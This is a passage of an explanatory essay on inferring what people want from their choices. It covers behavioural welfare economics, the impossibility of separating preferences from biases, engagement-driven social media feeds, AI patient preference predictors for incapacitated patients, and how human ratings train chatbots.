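In practice, researchers often look for conditions in which people choose well, and trust the choices made under them. Woodford (2017), in *Individualistic Welfare Analysis in the Age of Behavioral Science*, calls such conditions an "ideal choice situation". His example is an experiment published in 2015 by the economists Hunt Allcott and Dmitry Taubinsky. A representative sample of Americans chose between ordinary and energy-saving light bulbs at various prices, with and without information that drew their attention to energy costs. They were substantially more willing to buy the energy-saving bulbs when they had the information. Allcott and Taubinsky treated the informed choices as people's true preferences and concluded that a modest subsidy for energy-saving bulbs would make people better off, but that banning ordinary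 bulbs would make them worse off.

An invented example shows how both conclusions can hold. Suppose an energy-saving bulb costs $4 more than an ordinary one, and information raises what people would pay for the energy-saving bulb by $2. Ann would pay $3 extra without the information and $5 with it, so she buys the ordinary bulb and misses a gain of $1. Bob would pay nothing extra without the information and $2 with it, so switching would cost him $2 even judged by what he would pay with the information. A subsidy of $2 leads Ann to switch and does not change Bob's choice. The total gain is $1, since the subsidy only moves money from taxpayers to Ann. A ban on ordinary bulbs forces both to switch, and Bob's loss of $2 exceeds Ann's gain of $1.

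The method depends on knowing which conditions are better. Energy costs are an easy case, because someone who overlooks them is missing a fact about the bulb. Bernheim and Taubinsky mention studies in which the weather at the time of choice affected decisions that had no immediate consequences, and nobody has a good reason to say that rain distorts judgment more than sunshine does. Researchers sometimes use experts, such as doctors for medical decisions, as a guide to what informed people would choose. But doctors may have different tastes from their patients, and their training may make them worry too much about illness.

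It is also unclear whether people choose better in advance. Woodford describes a theory by Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson in which people imagine distant consequences less clearly than close ones. If that is right, the woman may be better informed about her supper in the evening, when she is hungry and can see the food, than she was that morning.

### Why behaviour can't separate aims from errors

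*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this difficulty is general. The paper divides an explanation of a person's behaviour into two parts. The reward function, $R$, describes what she wants, and the planner, $p$, describes how she turns that into actions, including all her biases. An explanation fits if $p(R) = \pi$, where $\pi$ is her behaviour in every situation.

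For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner makes the explanation fit. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that ignores $R$ and always produces $\pi$. So even perfect knowledge of how someone behaves doesn't rule out any hypothesis about what she wants. The woman's choice between cake and salad has at least five explanations:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Salad | Well in the morning, badly in the evening |
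| Cake | Badly in the morning, well in the evening |
| Salad when she orders in the morning, cake when she orders in the evening | Always well |
| Cake when she orders in the morning, salad when she orders in the evening | Always badly |
| Nothing in particular | By a fixed habit |

All five predict the same orders, so watching her for another year wouldn't help. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the theorem, points out that one of two such theories may seem more plausible at the start, but no data will change their relative probability. Asking her doesn't solve the problem by itself either, because her answer is one more piece of behaviour. If she says she wants salad, we still have to assume that she knows what she wants and is telling the truth.

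Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when theories fit the data equally well, doesn't help here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. If we reverse both what a person wants and how they choose based on what they want, the two reversals cancel out. The predictions stay the same, and the program needs only a couple of extra minus signs. Wanting salad and slipping in the evening is the reverse of wanting cake and slipping in the morning, so we can't use simplicity to choose between them.

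The last three explanations in the table are among the simplest possible, because a program that produces them needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A realistic account of a person needs much more, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and explain, for instance, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A preference for simplicity would therefore favour the absurd explanations over the realistic one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this step without proving it, but their argument is plausible, and the result about reversed explanations doesn't depend on it.

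A model therefore needs assumptions that don't come from the data, and some are better than others. A common one is that people choose at random around what they want, so that the probability of choosing an option rises with its value:

$$P(x) \propto e^{V(x)}$$

This allows for slips but not for systematic errors. If the woman orders equally often in the morning and in the evening, she will choose cake half the time, and a model that ignores the time of day will assign cake and salad the same value for her. A stronger assumption is that people have a particular bias, such as giving too much weight to immediate pleasure, whose strength can be estimated from the data. A model built on this assumption could imply that she wants salad, but only because its builders had decided in advance that people make their mistakes in the evening.

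Bernheim and Taubinsky suggest a weaker assumption in response to the case of a masochist who always does what he likes least. If he really has the aims we attribute to him, we should be able to imagine a situation in which he would act on them. If we can't, we should suspect that we made them up. This assumption rules out the idea that the woman always chooses badly, because she never acts on the aims we would then have to attribute to her. It doesn't help us decide between salad and cake, because she sometimes acts on each aim.

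Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is compatible with people knowing what others want. People often agree when they judge each other's aims and lapses, but that agreement must come partly from shared assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as reasonable, which they can't have learned from behaviour alone. The test for misunderstanding also relies on such assumptions, for example that Norman is sincere when he says he thought the apple was an orange. Few people would dispute that assumption, which is much harder to doubt than the claim that people are wiser in the morning.

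### When choosing is part of the experience

So far, the options have been the same whoever does the choosing. But making a choice can also bring guilt, pride or anxiety that the person wouldn't feel if someone else had chosen. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, borrow the example of Norma, who has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She is selfish but hates being responsible for leaving her friend with nothing, so she always splits it equally.

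Suppose a woman can keep $20 or split it equally with someone else, and the guilt of keeping it all would be as bad for her as losing $15. Keeping everything is worth $5 to her and an equal split is worth $10, so she splits the money. If somebody else gave her all of it, she would feel no guilt and would be $20 better off. An adviser who learned from her choices would conclude that she is better off with an equal split, and would wrongly recommend giving her $10 rather than $20. Offering to let someone else give her all the money wouldn't reveal the mistake, because she would feel responsible for accepting the offer.

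Let $U(X,x)$ be the value to a person of choosing $x$ from the set of options $X$. Adding any amount $W(X)$ that depends only on the set makes every option in it better or worse by the same amount, so she makes the same choices. We therefore can't learn $W$ from her choices, and without it we can't tell whether she is better off with one set of options than with another.

To measure what choices leave out, Bernheim and colleagues ran an online experiment about dividing money between two people. Sometimes the participant chose the division, sometimes a computer did, and sometimes the participant could quietly opt out of choosing. For each option, participants reported how they expected to feel. The researchers used participants' own choices to estimate how much each feeling mattered to them, then applied those weights to the feelings participants expected when the computer chose. This meant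 the researchers didn't have to decide for themselves how much guilt should count.

Participants were better off with any division when the computer chose it without showing them the alternative than when they chose it themselves. The difference was larger for less equal divisions. Their choices therefore exaggerated how much better an equal division was for them, and could suggest that they would rather receive the equal division when they would actually rather receive the unequal one. Just knowing about an alternative that would have paid them more also made them worse off.

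Happiness and satisfaction didn't capture all of this. Other feelings helped predict choices even after the researchers allowed for measurement error, much as a sense of purpose did for the Cornell students. In other surveys, people said negative emotions led them to put off important decisions about their money, health and careers, so the problem extends beyond games with strangers.

The results depend on the assumption that a feeling has the same weight whoever makes the choice. Bernheim and colleagues checked that the weights were similar in different kinds of decision, including decisions about opting out. They couldn't check this when the computer chose, because the participants then made no choice that could reveal the weights. The method also counts only what people feel. Bernheim and Taubinsky's own chapter describes a forgetful vegan who cooks her vegetables in olive oil, even though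 they taste better in butter and she would forget having used it. Her reason is moral, and a list of her feelings might leave it out.

### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media companies collect data on far more choices than any experiment does, and many of their ranking algorithms predict what a user will click on, watch or reply to. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that such data contain a disproportionate share of fast, emotional reactions, so the algorithms learn more about what people react to than about what they would want on reflection.

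Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that this could happen even if a company wanted only to make its users happy and did not care about advertising. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

Their model gives each user a reflective self and an impulsive self. Each item in the feed is worth $\bar v$ on average to the reflective self while she is still interested, and costs her $W$, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item, she stays interested with probability $q$. Each item also has a probability $p$ of appealing to the impulsive self, in which case the user goes on to the next item automatically. If she visits the site at all, the expected number of items she looks at is

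$$\frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

and the expected value of the visit to her reflective self is

$$\frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the items she looks at while she is interested. The second covers the items she looks at afterwards because she can't stop, which give her nothing and cost her $W$ each. With $\bar v = 2$ and $W = 1$, the formulas give:

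| Content | $p$ | $q$ | Items per visit | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| More tempting | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Much more tempting | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| As tempting as she will tolerate | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

A visit of ten items can be the best in the table or worthless, and the company can't tell which from its length. More tempting content makes visits longer until the reflective self decides that the site is no longer worth opening, and then the visits stop. Whether people come back is therefore better evidence of the site's value to them than how long they stay, but this evidence comes too late to help a user who has already left for good.

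Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, studies whether users could correct the algorithm themselves, using a similar model in which the reflective self decides whether to open an item and the impulsive self decides how long to stay. Suppose tempting videos hold a user for ten minutes on average, and the videos she values hold her for four. If she opens every valued video, the valued ones bring the site more viewing time only if she opens fewer than 40% of the tempting ones. Until the algorithm learns this, she gives up whatever small reward the tempting videos she skips would have brought her, so skipping them is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead. In the model, adding a button that signals disinterest and takes a little effort to use makes correcting the algorithm much easier, because she can tell the site what she wants without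 refusing to watch.

These models show what could go wrong. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence of actual problems from a study of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. The study collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

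People rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's tweets were also much angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations. Readers felt angrier, sadder and more anxious after reading them, but also a little happier. So what people clicked on clearly differed from what they said they wanted for political tweets, while for tweets in general the algorithm seems to have done no harm by users' own account. The study covers Twitter in early 2023, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users as a whole.

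Newer studies have tried to build feeds from what people say they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), some participants described their wishes in an interview, then compared the resulting feed with a baseline that didn't use their answers. Of these, 48% preferred the new feed, 29% preferred the baseline and 23% had no preference. Participants who set up their feed manually were almost evenly split, with 33% preferring their own feed and 28% preferring the baseline. An interview may draw out wishes that people can't easily express through settings.

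For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. When participants designed a feed for an imaginary person, they chose more reliable sources and found the result more satisfying than a feed designed to maximise engagement. The study can't show how common the gap is, because the researchers chose only people who had it. Choosing for an imaginary person may also reveal what people think others should read, which isn't always what they would enjoy themselves.

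A more cautious approach is for the system to recommend nothing when it isn't confident. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, consider apps that suggest places to go, where a disappointing restaurant across town can waste the user's evening. They propose two rules: recommend a place only if it is likely to be worth the journey, or only if the user is unlikely to have found something much better. They test these rules on simulated travellers, because nobody can observe the evening a real person would have had otherwise. In the simulation, they define how much each traveller benefits from each outing. A real app would have to estimate that benefit from clicks, ratings or statements, so its designers would still need to know which of these to trust.

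### Is the stated wish the true one?

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones. They acknowledge that this is a choice of perspective, and their model works without any evidence for it. If we relabelled the impulsive self as the true one, the model would predict the same visits, but the reflective self would now be spoiling the user's fun by repeatedly closing an app they enjoy. This isn't always absurd, since people sometimes say they want to watch serious documentaries and then happily watch comedies.

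The Twitter study gives a more serious reason for doubt. Milli and colleagues rearranged each person's tweets according to what the person said they wanted. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. The wish to hear only from one's own side is apparently considered as well as impulsive, and satisfying it may leave a person worse informed, however firmly they hold it.

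That problem may partly come from how the study measured wishes. Participants could answer only yes, no or indifferent, which left many ties. When Milli and colleagues broke the ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility towards the other side fell sharply without an increase in tweets from the reader's own side. But the tie-break relied on the researchers' own judgment about which tweets are better, which the participants hadn't asked for.

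Stated wishes can also be mistaken. People may say they want accurate news because it sounds respectable, or give too much weight to reasons that are easy to defend, as in Hsee's lay rationalism. But the MovieLens members' forecasts agreed well with their later ratings, so what people say in advance can contain much information that their past behaviour lacks. It is better to compare a stated wish with the person's judgment afterwards than to assume that reflection is always right.

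For some content, a site can tell which choice is better for a user without a separate measure of her welfare. Under Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, if the site counts both her clicks and her answers about what she wants to see, a post ranks below another that beats it on both. Clicking on clickbait is a mistake in Bernheim and Taubinsky's sense if the headline promises something that the article doesn't contain and the user, once she understands this, would choose to read something else. The site can establish that by checking what she expected to find, without deciding whether she ought to read gossip. A furious political post is harder to judge, because she usually knows what she will get when she opens it. If she keeps opening such posts and saying that she would rather not see them, her choices and statements don't show which is the mistake.

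## Does an accurate prediction carry the weight of a person's own decision?

A quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to decide when a key medical decision is due, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026). Someone else then has to choose for them, and ethicists have proposed models that would predict what the patient would have chosen.

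In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman, S, whose heart stopped. Paramedics revived her, but lack of oxygen had severely damaged her brain. Six months later, she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would have wanted to be kept alive.

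### How others decide for a patient

Medical ethics has a widely accepted order of standards for such cases:

1. **Expressed wishes.** Doctors and relatives follow what the patient said or wrote while she could still decide, ideally in an advance directive. This is a document that states how doctors should treat her, or who should decide for her, if she loses capacity.
2. **Presumed wishes.** If she left no instructions that fit the situation, her relatives try to make the decision she would have made, judging by her values, past choices and remarks. Ethicists call this substituted judgment.
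3. **Best interests.** If nobody knows enough about her values, they choose what would benefit her most, judged by what a reasonable person would want in her situation.

Relatives try to decide as the patient would have, because medicine often has no single best answer. Tube feeding may keep S alive for years without restoring awareness, and people differ about whether that is worth having. Deciding by her values respects the autonomy she had. Relatives seem well placed to do this because they know her, and letting them decide also respects their place in her life.

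### How well relatives know what patients want

Researchers use hypothetical cases to test how well relatives predict patients' choices. A patient says, for example, whether she would want doctors to restart her heart if she had been in a coma for months after a stroke, and a relative separately guesses her answer. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise 16 such studies, with 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and relatives. The relatives were right about 68% of the time. Relatives the patients had chosen did no better than the next of kin the law would appoint.

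Talking about the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help in those studies either. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies of dementia and other brain disease, where the results are more mixed. In one study of 300 pairs of patients and relatives, the odds of a correct guess were 1.9 times as high if the two had discussed end-of-life care in detail. In another, with 2,750 pairs, discussion made relatives less uncertain but no less likely to be wrong.

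Relatives tend to overestimate how well they know a person's wishes. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) studied 667 people over 50 in Switzerland whose partners took the same survey. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well, but 27% were wrong about whether their partner would want resuscitation. More of them, 81%, were right about whether their partner would refuse life-prolonging treatment if recovery of mental capacity was unlikely. But 95% of the people in the study would refuse it, so assuming that everyone would refuse would have been more accurate than the partners' predictions.

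Relatives' real decisions may also depart from a patient's wishes because the relatives aren't trying to predict those wishes. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates, the people who decide for a patient, focused more on the patient's well-being than on her preferences.

### How stable patients' own wishes are

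Patients' wishes also change. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, more than half of the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* found that, among frail older people recovering from an acute illness, the importance they gave to being comfortable was stable for 86%, but the importance they gave to extending life was stable for only 61%.

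Counting everyone who ever changes their mind exaggerates how quickly a written wish goes out of date. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of changing her answer at each assessment after the first. The chance that she has changed it at least once is 20% after two assessments and $1 - 0.8^4$, or 59%, after five, even though she is no more likely to change it at any one assessment. Murali and colleagues found more change in studies with more assessments.

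The reason a patient's preference changes also matters. The review links changes to patients' health, their emotional state and how well they understand their prognosis. A patient who stops wanting aggressive treatment after learning that it can't cure her has a better-informed preference, but that may not be true of a patient who refuses it during a week of despair.

### Predicting what a patient would want

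If relatives are wrong a third of the time, a simple rule might do as well. Shalowitz and colleagues built one from opinion polls. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that she will afterwards be able to reason, remember and communicate, and that she doesn't want it otherwise. The rule used no information about the individual patient, but in the scenarios where they could test it, which were easier than average, it was right in 78.5% of cases and relatives were right in 78.4%.

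In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into a proposal for a Patient Preference Predictor. Researchers would survey a large number of people about what treatment they would want in various medical situations and record facts such as their age, sex and religion. A statistical model would then estimate what a patient with similar characteristics would want. Rid and Wendler suggested that doctors and relatives could use the result as an aid to discussion, a default that relatives could overrule, or a default that they could overrule only with a compelling reason.

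Earp and colleagues proposed the personalised version in 2024. Its builders would fine-tune (further train) a language model on material by or about the patient, such as medical records, recorded conversations with doctors, emails, or answers to questionnaires about her values. They could give medical material more weight by training on it more often. Such a model might predict that S would want tube feeding to continue even if most women of her age would not.

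Nobody has yet published a test of this language-model version, but *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025, *NEJM AI*) describes a first working predictor. They used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of older people to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used information that medical records are likely to contain, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. They trained the models on four fifths of the participants and tested them on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every fifth had been tested. All three models predicted better than the participants' partners did, and accuracy reached 70.6%.

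For comparison, guessing that everyone wanted resuscitation would be right about 59% to 65% of the time. That is the range of respondents who wanted it across three analyses of the same Swiss survey.

| Prediction | Correct |
|---|---|
| Relatives, all scenarios in 16 studies | 68% |
| Relatives, easier scenarios | 78.4% |
| Simple rule from opinion polls, same easier scenarios | 78.5% |
| "Yes" to resuscitation for everyone, Swiss survey | 59–65% |
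| Best model of Starke and colleagues, Swiss survey | 70.6% |

The best model is therefore roughly six to twelve percentage points more accurate than a guess made without knowing anything about the person. This is useful when relatives do no better, but it still leaves much uncertainty about what an individual wants.

In a later paper, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) suggest that a model built from a long interview could reach about 85% accuracy, much better than most relatives. But that is the adjusted figure for Park and colleagues' digital twins, whose raw agreement with people was 69%. Relatives do about as well in the medical scenarios, though the questions were very different.

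Accuracy also depends on what counts as the right answer. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023) reports that only 9.3% of Swiss respondents knew roughly how likely a 70-year-old is to survive resuscitation outside a hospital. People who overestimated the chances were more likely to want to be resuscitated. A model that learns from such answers will reproduce preferences that may rest on a mistake.

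Earp and colleagues (2026) say the predictor should look for treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, rather than the treatment she would actually have chosen. If a morbid fear of needles would have stopped her agreeing to a drip, they think doctors should still give her the drip once she is unconscious. This is close to an informed-preference theory. However, they propose testing the predictor by comparing its predictions with what competent people say they would want in hypothetical scenarios. A model that correctly discounted the fear of needles would fail that test whenever the patient said she would refuse the drip.

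### What a decision adds to a forecast

Suppose these problems disappear and a model can predict perfectly what S would have decided. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued in *Deciding for Others* (1990) that a prediction would still differ from a decision. They thought it a mistake to treat an advance directive as just very good evidence of what the patient would choose, because directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary". A performative statement carries out an act instead of describing something. Saying "I promise", for example, makes a promise. They likewise called a competent patient's informed choice "an act of will, not the mere expression of a preference".

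Funer and Hempeler use this distinction to explain why expressed wishes take priority over presumed ones. They also argue that a directive is direct evidence of a preference the patient formed, while a model only infers what she is likely to prefer. This second reason depends on how accurate models become, and a vague directive from 20 years ago could already be worse evidence than a good model. If even a perfect forecast would lack something that the patient's own decision has, it must be whatever makes the decision an act.

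An accurate prediction that a person would consent does not give anyone her permission. If a surgeon knows for certain that a conscious, competent patient would agree to an operation if asked, but operates without asking, he wrongs her. She gets the treatment she would have chosen, but she never agreed to it. Promises work the same way. If your friend would have promised to lend you her car had you asked, but you never asked, you can't complain when she drives off in it.

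The same answer can be evidence of a preference or a decision, depending on where a person gives it. A man who ticks "yes" to resuscitation in the Swiss survey has told researchers what he prefers. If he ticks the same box on an advance directive, he has told his doctors what to do. This difference remains even if he thought harder about the survey.

Deciding can also settle what a person wants. S might have been torn between her fear of living without awareness and her belief that life is sacred. Writing a directive would have made her work out which mattered more. A model might correctly estimate a 60% chance that she would have refused tube feeding. There might be nothing more to discover about what she wanted, as with the students who ranked two bets differently depending on which question they were asked.

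The distinction matters most when a decision and a forecast conflict. Suppose a woman signs a directive at 60 refusing a ventilator. Ten years later she hasn't changed it, but a very accurate model predicts from her emails and conversations that she would now accept one. If the directive is only evidence, newer and better evidence should outweigh it. If it is a decision, it stands until she revokes it. Wills work this way. If a man's will leaves his house to his nephew, the nephew inherits it even if everyone knows the man had come to prefer his niece.

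It seems too rigid to let the woman die because of a form she would have torn up if reminded of it. A directive has authority because it lets her control what happens to her, and a form she has forgotten gives her little control. Buchanan and Brock are right that a directive is more than evidence, but doctors still need evidence to judge whether she meant it to apply to her current situation.

Their distinction doesn't help relatives who want to overrule a predictor. S made no decision, so her husband's view of what she would have wanted is also a prediction and has no more authority than the model's. If S had named him to decide for her, that would have been her own decision, and it would give his choices an authority that doesn't depend on his accuracy. This may be why people care who decides for them, even though the relatives they choose predict no better than others.

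### Reasons the patient would endorse

Some critics argue that an accurate prediction can still fail to respect a patient if it rests on the wrong reasons. S might have refused tube feeding because of what she believed about a life without awareness, but not because most women of her age would refuse it. The philosophers Stephen John and Nathaniel Sharadin also object that a machine can't appreciate the reasons behind a patient's preference.

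The personalised version partly answers the complaint about demographic data, because it uses the person's own words and choices. To the objection that a predictor can't appreciate a person's reasons, Earp and colleagues reply in 2026 that relatives often can't either. Knowing whether a grandfather wants treatment in a coma helps us respect his autonomy, even if we don't know why he wants it or not. They add that a language model could point to evidence, such as an email in which a man wrote that he would never want to be kept alive in the state a friend's father was in after a stroke. Relatives could then weigh the email against everything else they know about him.

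The suggestion about evidence is better than the comparison with the grandfather. If the grandfather told his family what he wanted, they are passing on his decision, which they can do without understanding it. Reasons matter more when someone infers a wish he never stated. Suppose he once said he would refuse a ventilator because he didn't want his wife to have to care for him, and she has since died. A relative who knows his reason will see that it no longer applies. A model could make the same inference, but only if his reason is in its data. Citing the email helps because it lets people check for mistakes of this kind, even if the email didn't produce the model's prediction.

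### Wishes about how others find out one's wishes

The philosopher Jakob Mainz objected to the original predictor on the grounds that a patient may also care how others work out what she wants. She might hate the idea of an algorithm using her old social media posts to decide whether she should live, even if it would reach the right answer.

Earp and colleagues (2026) answer that the predictor should be optional. People should say in advance whether they want it and which data it may use, and doctors should respect a refusal. If a patient has said nothing, relatives can decide whether to use it. This is a good answer for people who state their wishes in advance. It also gives the prediction some of the authority it lacked, because a patient who chooses the predictor has chosen how others should make decisions for her.

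But the people who most need a predictor left no instructions, and many of them never said whether they would want one used. Earp and colleagues (2024) suggest that the predictor might also predict how the patient would want others to decide. That won't satisfy someone who objects to having her wishes inferred, because the predictor would have to infer that objection too.

*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% would want doctors to use a predictor if an accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2% would not. It is therefore reasonable to guess that S would have agreed to the use of a predictor, but that guess is another prediction and doesn't amount to her consent.

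In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made decisions as surrogates supported the idea of a predictor, but a common view was that surrogates should determine how the decision is made. The other five would not use a predictor because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests.

A prediction could still be relevant to those five. On both the evidential and the constitutive view, a good prediction of what S would want helps to show what is good for her, even if it lacks the authority of a decision.

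### Helping people decide in advance

Funer and Hempeler conclude that enthusiasm for prediction should not distract from the simpler aim of getting more people to state their wishes while they can. They don't oppose predictors, since some patients will always lack a usable advance directive. But they think software could remove many of the obstacles to writing one. Reminders in medical records could prompt doctors to start the conversation. An app could simulate life with different disabilities and let users say which outcomes they would accept. A language model could explain treatments in plain words and point out contradictions in a draft.

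A predictor could also help a person make her own decision. Funer and Hempeler describe a proposed algorithm that tells a person what share of people like her would choose resuscitation. She could then accept, reject or change the choice it suggests. If she really considers the suggestion, her response is her own decision. If she is tired and clicks "accept" because the form is already complete, her response is little more than the model's guess, though it looks like a decision. Funer and Hempeler also warn that such tools might steer people towards certain choices or give them false information.

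Earp and colleagues object that campaigners have promoted advance planning for decades with little success. They cite a review that found no evidence that planning makes patients more likely to get the care they want. Part of the problem is that wishes don't reach the people who treat the patient. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* mentions a study in which patients' expressed wishes matched the orders in their medical records in 30.2% of cases. A better predictor won't fix that, because these patients had already said what they wanted.

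Murali and colleagues instead take patients' frequent changes of mind as a reason for planning to prepare patients and families to decide when the time comes, rather than try to fix the decision years ahead. This suits patients who will still be able to take part, but it is less help to someone like S, who lost capacity in a morning at 26. Even a short directive naming her husband or her parents would have settled who should decide for her.

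### When the patient can still decide

Doctors need a prediction for S because they can't ask her. When doctors can ask a competent adult, they must normally respect that patient's refusal, even if they can predict the patient's welfare better than the patient can.

Suppose a woman refuses an amputation that would save her life. A model trained on thousands of patients' experiences correctly predicts that she would adapt and be glad within a year that she had the operation. Her doctor should tell her about the forecast and might introduce her to people who have had the operation. If she still refuses, he may not operate, even though the forecast is evidence that refusing is bad for her.

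This authority has limits. A refusal of treatment controls what others may do to a person's body, while a demand for treatment is also a claim on other people's work and resources. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) describes the view that doctors may turn down unreasonable requests, such as antibiotics for a viral infection. Competent adults can also delegate decisions. Someone who lets an app choose her films or her route to work has authorised it to act on its predictions, and she can withdraw that permission whenever she likes.

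What doctors should do for the patient who is afraid of needles depends on whether she can still decide. While she is awake and competent, she can refuse the drip, and her doctors have to accept it even if they know that the refusal goes against her deeper values. Once she is unconscious, Earp and colleagues would have them follow those values and insert the needle. The cases differ because she has refused in the first, though her values and her fear may be exactly the same in both.

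## Are people who rate AI answers reporting a fact or settling it?

When a competent patient refuses a drip, her refusal settles what her doctors may do. It is less clear what a rater settles when a company pays her to pick the better of two chatbot answers. She may be reporting that one answer is more accurate, guessing which one the company would choose, or voting on how the chatbot should behave. Her click looks the same in each case, but which of these she is doing determines whether other raters can show that she is wrong and whether a model could do her job.

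### How comparisons train a chatbot

A language model first learns to predict text from large collections of writing, some of it false or abusive. Companies then adjust it, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Coyne describes in four steps. Raters rank different answers to the same prompt. If several people have rated the same answers, the designers combine their rankings. They use the results to train a reward model, which can score any answer, including ones nobody has rated. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often.

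As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* explains, this usually relies on the same assumption as in the café example, that people's choices vary randomly around what they want. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of two answers, the odds that a rater prefers A are $e^{r_A - r_B}$ to 1. If 60% of raters prefer A, the best-fitting scores differ by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. A could be slightly better for everyone, with some raters choosing B by mistake, or much better for 60% of people and much worse for the rest. In either case, a language model that learns only to maximise its score will give answer A every time.

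### Three readings of a rating

On Coyne's extension reading, raters stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every answer. A rater should answer as the designers would, and they can overrule her whenever they think she hasn't. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained on ratings, fits this reading. Its researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", answered raters' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a soft cutoff when hiring raters.

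If ratings are evidence, each one gives the designers a reason to believe something. That belief may be about the world, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or about a community, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. Anthropic's 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant comes close to this view. Its researchers let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, didn't select them for agreement, and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd.

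On the authority reading, a rating gives the designers a reason to act, even if they disagree with it and even if no answer is correct. Coyne doesn't think a lone rater has this authority just because a company hired her. But a random and representative group might have it, as a "mini-legislature", if the company consents. Coyne's example is jury learning, a 2022 method in which a developer chooses whose ratings should determine what counts as a toxic comment, and in what proportion. Because the developer picks the jury, the jury has a weaker claim to represent anyone.

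Coyne shows that each reading calls for a different way of collecting ratings:

| Reading | Whom to choose | What to ask | What disagreement means | How to combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Which answer best fits company policy? | Someone has misjudged what the designers want | Majority |
| Evidence of a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Someone is wrong | Majority |
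| Evidence of a community's views | A representative sample, or good judges of local opinion | Would most people find this offensive? | The community is divided | Record the share on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to say this? | People want different things | A fair procedure, such as majority rule |

A company that removes raters for disagreeing with its staff can't consistently claim that the public decided how its chatbot behaves. Coyne worries that such claims would make the company seem less responsible for harm than it is. It is more consistent to treat ratings as both evidence of the right answer and a decision with authority. People accept a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to get things right and partly because randomly chosen citizens have the standing to decide.

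Many instructions don't specify which reading applies. OpenAI told the InstructGPT raters to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but a rater could judge "harmless" by company policy, by her own standards or by her community's. Coyne suspects this ambiguity is one reason raters often disagree.

He proposes splitting "better" into separate questions. Designers should treat ratings of answers about a dose as evidence of the correct dose, and ratings of offensiveness as evidence of community standards. They can mostly decide the chatbot's tone themselves, since the chatbot is their product. Representatives of the public should decide whether it takes a stance on a political controversy.

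### What a 60–40 split means

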